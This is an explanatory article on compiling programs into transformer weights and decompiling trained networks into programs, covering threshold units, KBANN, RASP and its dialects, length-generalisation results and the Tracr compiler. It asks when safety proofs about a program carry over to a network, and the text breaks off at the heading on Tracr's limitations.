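# Programs compiled into transformers, and the line between neural and symbolic AI

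## Neural networks, symbolic programs and the transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Its behavior depends on numbers called weights, which training normally sets. A computer program is a set of explicit instructions that a person can read. Researchers can now compile certain programs into network weights with a fixed procedure and no training, and they can decompile certain trained transformers into short programs. These conversions raise the question of whether a safety finding about a program also holds for the corresponding network, and vice versa.

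Safety evidence is any test result, internal finding, proof or argument offered as a reason to believe that a system will not cause harm. For example, an engineer might prove that a short program never prints a password. If a compiler then turns the program into a network, the proof applies to the network only if the compiler makes no mistakes and the network's arithmetic is precise enough. If a researcher instead recovers a program from a trained network and proves the same thing about the program, the proof applies to the network only on inputs where the program and the network agree, and we may not know which inputs those are.

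### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A table of weights assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers, and the model also encodes the token's position in the text. The model then keeps one vector for each position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds the result of its computation to them. The running total at a position is called its residual stream. Because layers add to this total instead of replacing it, a late layer can still use what an early layer added.

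Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, is the only step that moves information between positions. The model uses its weights to turn the vector at each position into three vectors called the query, the key and the value. To decide how much position 3 takes from position 2, the model multiplies the query of position 3 by the key of position 2, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores for position 3 into positive shares that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Position 3 then receives the average of the values, weighted by those shares. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

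The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a table of weights, applies a simple function to each resulting number, such as "keep it if it is positive, otherwise replace it with 0", and multiplies the result by a second table to get a vector that it adds to the residual stream.

A toy transformer with a single layer can mark every "b" that comes directly after an "a". In this example, the input is the three tokens "a b b", and each token has a vector with four places. Place 1 holds 1 for the token "a", place 2 holds 1 for the token "b", and places 3 and 4 start at 0. (A real vector would also carry the position.) The attention step copies place 1 of the preceding token into place 3, so a 1 in place 3 means that the preceding token was an "a". The MLP then puts 1 into place 4 wherever places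 2 and 3 both hold 1.

| Position | Token | At the start | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | b | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | b | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

Only position 2 ends with a 1 in place 4, which is correct. Position 1 has no predecessor, so it reads itself and gets a misleading 1 in place 3. This doesn't affect the result, because the token "a" has a 0 in place 2, and the MLP needs a 1 in both places.

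The table's values are also rounded. If the weights give the preceding position a score of 10 and every other position a score of 0, softmax assigns the preceding position a share of about 0.9999 rather than 1. Position 3 therefore also receives a small share of the "a" from position 1, and place 3 actually holds about 0.00005. A larger score would reduce that share but not eliminate it.

A full language model stacks dozens of layers, and a last table of weights turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values. The training program runs the model on stretches of text and computes a number called the loss, which is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. It then uses calculus to find, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss,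 adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the process many times. This method, called gradient descent, needs the model's components to be smooth, because a component that jumps from 0 to 1 has no slope to follow. In Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that the training algorithm "basically requires all the modules in the system to be differentiable". The vectors in a trained model have hundreds or thousands of unlabeled entries, unlike the four labeled places in the toy.

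### What people mean by "symbolic" and "neural"

In everyday use, a symbolic system applies explicit rules written by a person to discrete symbols, while a neural system passes continuous numbers through weights learned in training. *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum* (Blank, Meeden and Marshall, 1992) describes the two in much the same way, calling the neural side "subsymbolic", and notes that people usually define each side by its tendencies rather than by any one decisive property.

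Their example of a symbol is the string "waiter" in a program about restaurants. The program works exactly as well if "xyz" replaces "waiter" throughout its data, because the string is an arbitrary label. A trained network might instead represent a waiter as a pattern of five numbers beginning +0.562, −0.891. A nearby pattern beginning +0.589, −0.900 would behave similarly, while an arbitrary replacement would give very different results. The form of a learned pattern reflects how it was used in training.

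The words "neural" and "symbolic" each bundle several properties: whether values are discrete or continuous, whether a label's form is arbitrary, whether a person or a training run produced the behaviour, and how small pieces combine into larger ones. Computing power does not separate the two, since, as Blank and colleagues point out, networks can be proven equivalent to Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. The properties also do not always occur together. For example, Blank and colleagues discuss BoltzCONS, a system that stores lists and trees, the classic data structures of symbolic AI, in a network's memory. Each tree corresponds to activity spread over many units and can be present to a degree, which seems neural. But an initial random assignment determines which units respond to which tree, and learning never changes it, so the patterns are as arbitrary as the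 string "waiter".

Other writers divide symbolic from neural systems differently. *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation* (Eliasmith and Bechtel, 2003) bases the difference on the ideas of computation and representation. *(Sub)Symbolic × (a)symmetric × (non)combinatory* (Rosenbloom, Joshi and Ustun, 2019) splits the old contrast into three two-way contrasts, which gives eight combinations, with the familiar symbolic and neural approaches in opposite corners. Writers still dispute whether "symbolic" and "neural" name separate kinds of system. The distinction is hard to apply to transformers and programs because a compiled transformer computes with continuous numbers but follows rules that a person wrote, while a program recovered from a trained network consists of explicit rules that nobody wrote.

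### Compiling AND into a single unit

The smallest example of compiling needs only one artificial neuron. A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, weights of 1 and 1, and a threshold of 1.5, the unit computes the logical operation AND:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Weighted sum | Exceeds 1.5? | Output |
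|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | 1 |

The unit in the table was built without training, since someone who knows the rule can write down its three numbers. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) gives a general recipe that also covers longer rules. Each condition that must be true gets a weight ω, and the threshold is (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of such conditions. The sum is Pω when all P hold, which is half a weight above the threshold, and (P − 1)ω when one is missing, which is half a weight below. A condition that must be false gets the weight −ω and doesn't change the threshold. For OR, where any one condition is enough, the threshold is ω/2. With P = 2 and ω = 1, the recipe gives the unit in the table.

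The recipe can fail if a compiler encodes two rules for the same conclusion in one unit. Suppose the conclusion follows either from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together or from conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7 together, and all seven feed the unit with weight ω. The unit has to fire on the first three, so its threshold must lie below 3ω. But then conditions 1, 3, 4 and 7, which don't prove the conclusion, add up to 4ω and also fire it. Towell and Shavlik's translator avoids this by giving each rule its own unit and joining the two with an OR unit.

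Smooth units introduce the imprecision already seen in the toy transformer. Towell and Shavlik use a logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, because they intend to train the network afterwards, and they commonly set ω to 4. The threshold for AND is then 6, and the unit outputs about 0.88 with both inputs on and about 0.12 with one on. The "keep it if positive" function of many MLPs does better on clean inputs. With weights of 1 and a threshold of 1, it outputs exactly 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the four input pairs. But it passes small errors along, so given the leaked 0.00005 from position 3 of the toy, it outputs 0.00005, where a hard threshold would output 0.

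Other weights compute the same function. A unit with weights 0.9 and 1.2 and a threshold of 1.5 also gives 0, 0, 0, 1 on the four rows, and training could easily produce something like it. Anything proved about one unit's outputs on those rows also holds for the other. The units differ on the inputs 0 and 1.4, which are not in any row: the first reaches 1.4 and stays off, while the second reaches 1.68 and fires. Agreement between a program and a network always applies to a particular set of inputs. Here a tester can try all four rows. Twenty on-off inputs have 1,048,576 combinations, and ten tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 have about 10 to the power 47, so a tester can only sample a language model's inputs.

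### From logic to networks and back, 1943 to the 1990s

McCulloch and Pitts introduced threshold units in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943) as an idealised model of the nerve cell. Their neuron either fires or does not. It fires when at least a fixed number of its incoming connections are active, unless any inhibitory connection is active. They proved that every net without loops can be described in propositional logic with time steps added, and that every suitable logical expression can be implemented by such a net. An expression is suitable if it is false whenever all its parts are false, because a neuron cannot fire without active input.

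McCulloch and Pitts applied their method of building neural nets from logical formulas to a heat illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while longer contact feels only cold. In their formula, the heat neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The cold neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They built the net for these conditions from smaller nets for delay, OR, AND, and "this but not that".

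McCulloch and Pitts recognised that an indefinite number of differently wired nets can realise any given expression, so behaviour alone does not identify the mechanism. To treat learning, which changes a real nervous system, they substituted a fictitious net with fixed connections and the same behaviour, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". Similarly, a program that reproduces a transformer's outputs does not necessarily describe how the transformer produces them.

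Compilers for whole programming languages followed half a century later. In *Neural Programming Language*, Siegelmann (1994) defined a language that could express any computer algorithm and showed how to compile it into a recurrent network (one whose activity feeds back into itself) that computes exactly what the program does in the same computation time. In *A Neural compiler*, Gruau, Ratajszczak and Wiber built a working compiler for Pascal. Their network grows from a single cell that divides and rewires itself according to a code derived from the program. To keep the network small, they allowed neurons that multiply or divide their inputs. The finished network has a fixed size, and so a fixed memory, which means the compiler cannot handle programs that request memory while running. For procedures that call themselves, the programmer generally has to set the maximum depth of the calls in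 advance.

Towell and Shavlik's system, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), compiles a set of rules into units and weights, adds near-zero connections so that training can bring in features the rules left out, and then trains the network on examples. They credited the translation of rules into neurons to McCulloch and Pitts and the logician Stephen Kleene, and claimed the idea of training the resulting networks as their own contribution. One test was to identify promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. The starting rules, taken from the biological literature, recognised none of the 53 promoters among 106 sequences. After training, the network classified unseen sequences better than six methods that learned from examples alone.

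KBANN's advantage was largest with few training examples, when its error rate was about 20 percentage points below that of an ordinary network. With the most data available, its error rate was still about four points lower on the promoter task, but two points higher on a second DNA task. Towell and Shavlik thought the rules might have kept the network from finding a better solution that was very different from them. Before training, the network makes the same classifications as the rules, so a proof about the rules also applies to the network. Training changes the weights, so the proof no longer applies.

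Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* shows how to convert the trained network back into rules. In its example, a unit Z has seven inputs. After training, three of the weights (for A, C and F) are near 6, four are near 1, and the threshold is 10.9. The method groups similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average, here 6.1 or 1.1, and checks which groups can affect the output. One large weight plus all four small ones totals 10.5, below the threshold, while any two large weights total 12.2, above it. The small weights never change the result, so the method drops them, leaving the rule "if 2 of {A, C, F} then Z".

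On unseen DNA sequences, the extracted rules did as well as the networks they came from. In earlier tests the rules had done better, which Towell and Shavlik attributed to the simplification discarding quirks of the training examples. For promoters, the method reduced a network of 3,000 connections to about a dozen rules, which they admitted were "somewhat murky". The method assumes that each unit keeps roughly the meaning it had before training and ends up close to 0 or 1. Networks that begin as rules meet both assumptions, but networks that begin from random weights, including every ordinary language model, do not.

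Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) presents TREPAN, an algorithm that approximates a trained network's behaviour without looking inside it. TREPAN queries the network and uses the answers to build a decision tree, a sequence of questions leading to an answer. The tutorial *Understanding the data*, which recommends a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, compares rule-extraction methods by the kinds of rule they can express, the quality of the rules, and how far the method looks inside the network. It lists accuracy and fidelity to the network as separate aspects of quality. A safety argument about a particular network needs fidelity. Rules that classify DNA better than the network does are useful to a biologist, but they misdescribe the network wherever they correct it.

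None of these networks had an attention step, so they had no natural way to represent a rule about which positions in a text should read from which others. RASP, a programming language for transformers, uses that kind of rule as its basic operation.

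## RASP, a programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) to describe what a transformer computes without choosing its weights. A RASP program works with sequences and selectors. A sequence has one value for each input position and corresponds to something stored in the residual stream. A selector is a table showing which positions each position reads from and corresponds to an attention pattern. RASP has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

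### The operations

Every program starts from two sequences: `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which numbers the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. They mirror the token and position information in the vectors that enter a transformer's first layer. The program builds everything else with four kinds of operation:

| Operation | What it computes | Transformer part |
|---|---|---|
| Element-wise | A new value at each position from the values already there, such as `indices + 1` | MLP |
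| `select` | A selector, by comparing a value at each reading position with a value at each position it might read from | Attention scores |
| `aggregate` | For each position, the average of a sequence over the positions it selects | Attention's weighted average |
| `selector_width` | For each position, the number of positions it selects | One or two attention heads and an MLP |

The attention heads in the last row are copies of the attention step that run in parallel in the same layer, each with its own weights. A selector's entries are true or false, and softmax can approximate them if all the selected positions get the same high score and all the others a strongly negative one. Weiss and colleagues put almost no limit on element-wise operations, reasoning that a large enough MLP can approximate nearly any function.

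As originally defined, RASP models a transformer encoder, which processes the whole input at once. Each position can therefore read from later positions as well as earlier ones, unlike in a language model.

### Reversing "abcd"

The program that reverses a string has two lines:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The program has to compute `length` with attention, which can average values but cannot add them. Every position selects all four positions and averages a sequence that holds 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, which gives (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/4. An element-wise operation then divides 1 by this average, so every position holds the length, 4.

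Position i then computes 4 − i − 1, or 3 − i, which is the position whose token it needs. In the selector `flip`, each row is a reading position and each column is a position it might read from:

| Reading position | 3 − i | 0 (a) | 1 (b) | 2 (c) | 3 (d) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | F | F | F | T | d |
| 1 | 2 | F | F | T | F | c |
| 2 | 1 | F | T | F | F | b |
| 3 | 0 | T | F | F | F | a |

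Each row has a single T, so `aggregate` passes that one token through and the output is "dcba".

The program also determines how many layers and heads are enough for a transformer to do the task. Each aggregation needs an attention head in a later layer than the aggregations it depends on. Computing the length takes a head in layer 1, and the MLP in layer 1 can compute 3 − i. The head that uses `flip` needs that number, so it goes in layer 2. Two layers with one head each are therefore enough if the vectors and MLPs are large enough, but RASP doesn't specify how large they must be. This is an upper bound, because a different program might need fewer layers or heads. Weiss and colleagues' compiler produces only this layout, but a later compiler, Tracr, also produces the weights.

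`selector_width` uses the same trick as `length`. For example, a program can count how often each letter of "hello" occurs, using a selector that is true where two positions hold the same letter. The first "l", at position 2, selects positions 2 and 3. The program makes every position select position 0 as well, so this "l" now selects three positions. Averaging a value that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere then gives 1/3. Dividing 1 by that and subtracting 1 gives the correct count, 2. The "h" at position 0 had already selected position 0, so the subtraction removes a real match, and a second head detects this and adds 1 back. If every input begins with a marker token that the program doesn't need to count, one head is enough.

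### Training transformers of the predicted size

Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks, including reversing, sorting, counting tokens and checking brackets, and trained four transformers of the predicted size on each, using inputs of up to 100 tokens. The best transformer for each task got more than 99.5% of output tokens right on seven of the tasks and 96% on the eighth, listing the distinct tokens from most to least frequent. So the predicted sizes were large enough, although the prediction for one bracket task relied on an operation outside standard RASP.

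They then trained smaller transformers to see whether the predicted size was necessary. With one layer instead of two, average accuracy on reversal fell from 99.9% to 23.1%, and doubling the number of heads raised it only to 41.2%. Accuracy on sorting fell only from 99.8% to 99.0%. With just 100 possible tokens, the one-layer transformer could apparently count how often each occurs and work out the sorted output from the counts. The RASP program is more general than the task required, because it sorts inputs from an alphabet of any size.

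The trained transformers did not always work the way the programs did. In the task of counting tokens in inputs that start with a marker, the attention pattern matched the program's selector. In reversal, the second-layer head matched the program's `flip` selector, but the first-layer head favoured the last position instead of spreading its attention evenly. The transformer therefore seems to have computed the length in a different way.

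Finally, they trained a separate transformer on each of three tasks, penalizing attention patterns that differed from the program's. All three reached at least 99% accuracy, with attention patterns that looked similar to the program's. A transformer can therefore represent these solutions, and gradient descent can find them when it is also trained to match the program's attention patterns. The comparison was visual and covered only attention, so it doesn't establish that the MLPs also followed the program.

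### Dialects that match transformers more closely

Standard transformers cannot run every RASP program exactly. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, object to three of RASP's assumptions. RASP gives unselected positions exactly zero attention, which softmax can't do. Its selectors can use any comparison, although a transformer's attention score is a product of a query and a key. It also assumes that an MLP can compute any function. Several researchers have since defined narrower dialects and worked out what those dialects can express.

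They usually describe these limits with formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, and a program recognises it by answering yes for the strings in the set and no for all others. The regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading each string once, symbol by symbol. The strings with an even number of a's form a regular language, since the machine needs only the states "even so far" and "odd so far". The strings with some number of a's followed by equally many b's do not form one, because the machine would have to remember a count that can be arbitrarily large.

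*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) describes B-RASP, a version of RASP restricted to true-or-false values. In an attention operation, a position finds the nearest or farthest position that meets a condition and reads a value there. The paper proves that B-RASP can recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the regular languages that can be built from single symbols by joining strings end to end, combining sets and taking everything outside a set, without an operation for unlimited repetition.

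The strings "ab", "abab", "ababab" and so on form a star-free language even though they repeat a pattern. They are the strings that don't start with b, don't end with a, and never contain "aa" or "bb", and a B-RASP program can check each of these conditions. The strings "aa", "aaaa", "aaaaaa" and so on are not star-free, because recognising them means telling even lengths from odd ones. B-RASP can check whether a matching position exists but can't count how many there are. Adding a position signal that alternates between 1 and −1 solves this case, but B-RASP still can't tell whether the number of b's in a mixed string is odd.

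Yang and colleagues also proved that B-RASP programs and transformers with hard attention, where each head reads from only one position, can be converted into each other. They showed that adding a layer always lets such a transformer recognise some language that it couldn't before. These results don't apply to softmax attention. They defend hard attention as a stepping stone, partly because real attention heads often concentrate on very few positions.

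**C-RASP.** Yang and Chiang's dialect can count. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet a condition, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with AND and NOT. To check whether brackets balance, it counts opening and closing brackets up to each position and records a violation wherever closing brackets are ahead. The string "())(" has two of each bracket but fails:

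| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation? | no | no | yes | no |

C-RASP can also recognise strings made of some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. These strings do not form a regular language. C-RASP can't decide whether a string contains an even number of a's, a task known as parity. It can count the a's, but it has no operation that finds the remainder after dividing by 2. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that no combination of its other operations can compute parity.

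Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program compiles exactly into a standard softmax transformer that works on inputs of any length. Attention spread evenly over the start marker and the first i positions produces a count divided by i + 1. In the example, position 3 gets 1/4 for opening brackets and 2/4 for closing ones. The denominators match, so comparing the fractions gives the same result as comparing the counts. They also proved that any transformer that uses fixed-precision numbers, as real ones do, can be converted into a formula in a logic equivalent to C-RASP.

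B-RASP and C-RASP can each do things the other can't. If b turns a switch on, a turns it off, and e leaves it unchanged, the strings that leave the switch on are those whose last symbol other than e is b, such as "abee". B-RASP can recognise these strings by finding the last symbol that isn't e and checking whether it's b. Huang and colleagues proved that C-RASP cannot recognise them, although a two-state machine can.

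*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley et al., 2023) introduces RASP-L, a version of RASP designed to include only operations that transformers seem able to learn. Each position can read only from itself and earlier positions, as in a language model. Values are small whole numbers. A program can compare two position indices or step to the next or previous one, but it cannot do other arithmetic on indices, because position vectors that support halving an index on inputs of length 20 may not do so on inputs of length 50. RASP-L also lets `aggregate` compute minimums and maximums as well as averages.

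A short RASP-L program can find the most frequent token in a string, but Zhou and colleagues found no short program for copying a string made of only a's and b's. A program can copy a string of distinct tokens by looking up its last output token in the original string and outputting the token that follows. With only two tokens, the last one written appears in many places, so the program has to track its position by index arithmetic. RASP-L does not correspond to a known class of formal languages, and Huang and colleagues point out that its definition is too informal for a proof that a task lies outside it.

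### The length-generalisation conjecture

Length generalisation means correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer trained to near-perfect performance is likely to generalise in this way if a simple RASP-L program solves the task at every length. They added that the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on longer inputs. The conjecture is based on a rough model in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data.

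They tested it by training language-model-style transformers from random weights on seven tasks:

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Trained to length 60 or more, near-perfect up to 150 |
| Find the most frequent token | Yes | Trained to length 10, median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copy a string of distinct tokens | Yes | Trained to length 40, perfect at 50 |
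| Sort | Yes | Trained to length 35 or more, strong at 50 |
| Copy a string of two repeating tokens | None found | Fails |
| Add decimal numbers | None found | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |

These seven results alone could reflect a rule fitted to known cases, since earlier work had already found addition and parity hard. Zhou and colleagues also changed the tasks so that short programs existed, and tested whether models then generalised. For addition, they put a letter before each digit so that a model could match digits by letter, and wrote the answer units first. The sum 54 + 37 = 91 becomes "a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9". Most models trained on more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even where a carry ran through every digit. With the same letters but the answer in the usual order, which needs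 a much longer program, models failed on such carries until the training data included more long carries.

Parity became learnable when the model wrote out its running result after each 1, along with a letter marking the place. All the models trained on lengths up to 40 were then correct at length 50. On the most-frequent-token task, however, writing out intermediate steps lowered accuracy when the format looked natural to people but needed a longer program.

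The conjecture also made a correct prediction where a rival theory failed. A transformer was trained to determine whether 20 bits are all 1, but the last five bits were always 1 in training. The rival theory, which measures simplicity by the degree of a polynomial, predicts that the model will ignore those five bits. The conjecture predicts that it will check for a 0 anywhere, because a one-line RASP-L program can do so. The trained transformer had 100% accuracy on inputs whose only 0 was among the last five bits.

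The conjecture doesn't predict how far a model will generalise. Finding the shortest program for a set of examples is also probably intractable, so nobody can check in advance whether the training data are varied enough.

### A formal version and its tests

Huang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised form of training. For each context length n, their procedure takes the transformers that give the right output on every input up to length n/2 and picks one whose complexity penalty is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The penalty rises with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and how much attention between distant positions comes from position alone.

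A "Limit Transformer" is a mathematical construct that handles inputs of every length with vectors of fixed size and precision. It can use position only through a repeating pattern, such as odd and even places, or through short fixed offsets, such as "the previous position". The theorem states that a Limit Transformer can compute a task if and only if the procedure keeps the penalty bounded and, beyond some value of n, always picks transformers that are correct up to the full length n.

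The proof relies on the bounded penalty, which leaves only finitely many distinct algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough, only correct ones remain. Huang and colleagues also proved that every C-RASP program translates into a Limit Transformer, even when the language is extended with repeating patterns and short offsets. Writing such a program for a task therefore shows that the idealised procedure will generalise on it.

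They used a communication argument to show that some tasks fall outside the class. If we cut an input of length 2N in half, a summary of the first half whose size grows only with log N is enough to compute everything that a Limit Transformer does on the second half. Copying an arbitrary string of N a's and b's needs N bits of information, because there are 2^N such strings, and no constant multiple of log N keeps up with N as the strings get longer. Copying arbitrary strings is therefore outside the class, and so is adding numbers with any number of digits.

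To test the theory on ordinary training, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs up to length 50 and measured generalisation at lengths 101 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the transformers generalised when a C-RASP program existed for the task and failed when none did. Huang and colleagues also took 17 regular languages from earlier work, found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four, which included parity and the on-off switch. Standard measures of language complexity predicted the results much less well. But Huang and colleagues chose the training settings by searching until a model did well at lengths up to 100, so a success shows that some setting generalises, and an arbitrary one might not.

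Later work supports the link between C-RASP and length generalisation for regular languages. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, a preprint from August 2026, gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, transformers generalised reliably to longer inputs on languages that have such a program, while accuracy on the others collapsed soon after inputs exceeded the training length.

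The theorem does not closely match real training, which uses only a sample of inputs and may not find a transformer close to the lowest penalty. It covers only models that learn a separate vector for each position or use no position information, while most current language models encode position differently. It also does not specify the input length at which generalisation begins. Without that length, someone who has tested a network only on short inputs cannot know whether the results hold for longer ones.

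*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), a preprint, proves that no algorithm can compute such a length for C-RASP in general. If one could, testing every input up to that length would decide whether two programs always agree, and no algorithm can decide this. The preprint gives a computable bound for the part of C-RASP that matches fixed-precision transformers, but the bound is exponential. Even so, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), also a preprint, describes the C-RASP framework as the most predictive one its authors know of.

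### Expressing a program and learning it

A RASP program shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Yang and colleagues note that other researchers have constructed softmax transformers that compute parity, but transformers fail to learn it in practice. Similarly, a transformer can represent the two-state machine for an on-off switch, but the transformers that Huang and colleagues trained did not generalise on it.

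*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether tasks with short programs are easy to learn. It suggests that a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations chaotically until training finds one worth improving. Its theory also predicts that some ordinary transformers can learn the parity of all the bits in an input, although RASP-L has no short program for it. This is consistent with the failures above, because a transformer can learn a task at the training lengths without generalising to longer ones.

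Even when a program correctly predicts that a network will generalise to longer inputs, this doesn't prove that the network runs that program. Zhou and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim trained weights will resemble compiled ones. Evidence of what a network runs has to come from inside it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, looked for such evidence by translating small trained transformers into another dialect, D-RASP.

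## How Tracr turns a program into weights

A RASP program shows how many layers and heads are enough for a task, but doesn't specify the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a RASP program, a vocabulary and a maximum input length into the weights of a working transformer.

The main example in this section is a three-line program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x":

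```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line puts 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere. The second makes each position select itself and all earlier positions. The third averages the 1s and 0s over the selected positions. For the input "x a x" the answers are 1, 1/2 and 2/3.

### From the program to a layout

Tracr first traces the program and builds a graph of its operations, with an arrow from each operation to every operation that uses its result. In the example, `tokens` leads to `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` both lead to `frac_prevs`.

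Tracr then works out which values each sequence can take. This set is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. If inputs have at most three tokens, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr finds the values with simple heuristics, which sometimes include a value that never occurs but never leave out one that does. Because this step requires a maximum length, the compiled transformer has a limit on input length that the RASP program does not.

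Tracr stores each variable in the residual stream in one of two ways. A categorical variable gets one entry per possible value, with a 1 in the entry for the current value and 0 in the others (a one-hot encoding). A numerical variable gets a single entry that holds the number itself. No two variables share an entry, even in different layers.

For inputs of up to three tokens made of "a" and "x", nine entries are enough: three for the token (a start marker, "a" or "x"), three for the index, one that always holds 1, and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Lindner and colleagues' version has a larger vocabulary and allows longer inputs, so it needs 14 entries, 12 for the input and two for the computed variables.

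### Translating the operations

Next, Tracr translates each operation separately into an MLP or an attention head, following RASP's own correspondence.

The MLP for `is_x` works as a lookup table. It can have one hidden unit for each possible token, and each unit reads its token's entry with a weight of 1. The second table of weights holds the answer for each token, 1 for "x" and 0 for everything else. At an "x", the unit for "x" outputs 1 and the MLP adds 1 to the `is_x` entry.

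In the attention head, the score for reading position i and source position j is

score(i, j) = 100 × (M(i, j) + ½ s(j)),

where M(i, j) is 1 if position i selects position j and 0 otherwise, and s(j) is 1 for the start marker and 0 for every other token. One way to produce this from a query and a key is to make the query of position i a list of the indices it selects. Position 1 selects indices 0 and 1, so its query is (100, 100, 0, 50), where the last number is for the start marker. The key of position 0 is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the product of the two is 100. The key of position 2 is (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives 0.

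| Reading position | Start marker | 0 (x) | 1 (a) | 2 (x) | Shares after softmax | Average of `is_x` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (x) | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | All on position 0 | 1 |
| 1 (a) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1/2 each on 0 and 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 (x) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1/3 each on 0, 1 and 2 | 2/3 |

The head uses the `is_x` entry as its value and writes the average into the `frac_prevs` entry. The start marker still receives some attention, but only about e^−50, or 2 × 10^−22, of what a selected position receives. That is far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, whereas the toy transformer with a score of 10 leaked 0.00005.

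The start marker matters when a position selects nothing, which never happens in this program because every position selects at least itself. If the second line used `<` instead of `<=`, each position would select only earlier ones, so position 0 would select nothing. Without the marker, its three scores would all be 0, softmax would spread its attention evenly, and its answer would be 2/3. With the marker, the only score above 0 would be the marker's 50, so position 0 would read the marker's `is_x` value, which is 0, and its answer would be 0.

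Tracr also uses the marker to compute `selector_width`. It gives the marker the same attention score as a selected position, so RASP's method of counting selected positions needs only one head.

### Assigning layers and assembling the weights

Tracr chooses a layer for each operation by finding the longest chain of operations leading to it. The head for `frac_prevs` needs the output of the MLP for `is_x`, so the MLP goes in layer 1 and the head in layer 2. The attention step in layer 1 and the MLP in layer 2 do nothing, and exist only because every layer has both parts. Tracr puts independent operations in the same layer where it can. For example, a program that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening brackets needs two averages, but it still compiles to two layers, with the last MLP doing the subtraction. The compiled model is always correct, but it may have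 more layers than necessary because the placement rules are heuristics.

Up to this point, Tracr works in an intermediate form called Craft, in which every direction in the residual stream has a label such as "token is x". Lindner and colleagues compare Craft to assembly language, which comes between source code and machine code. In the last stage, Tracr merges the heads and MLPs that share a layer, splits each head into query, key, value and output matrices, and writes out the weights.

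### What Tracr cannot compile

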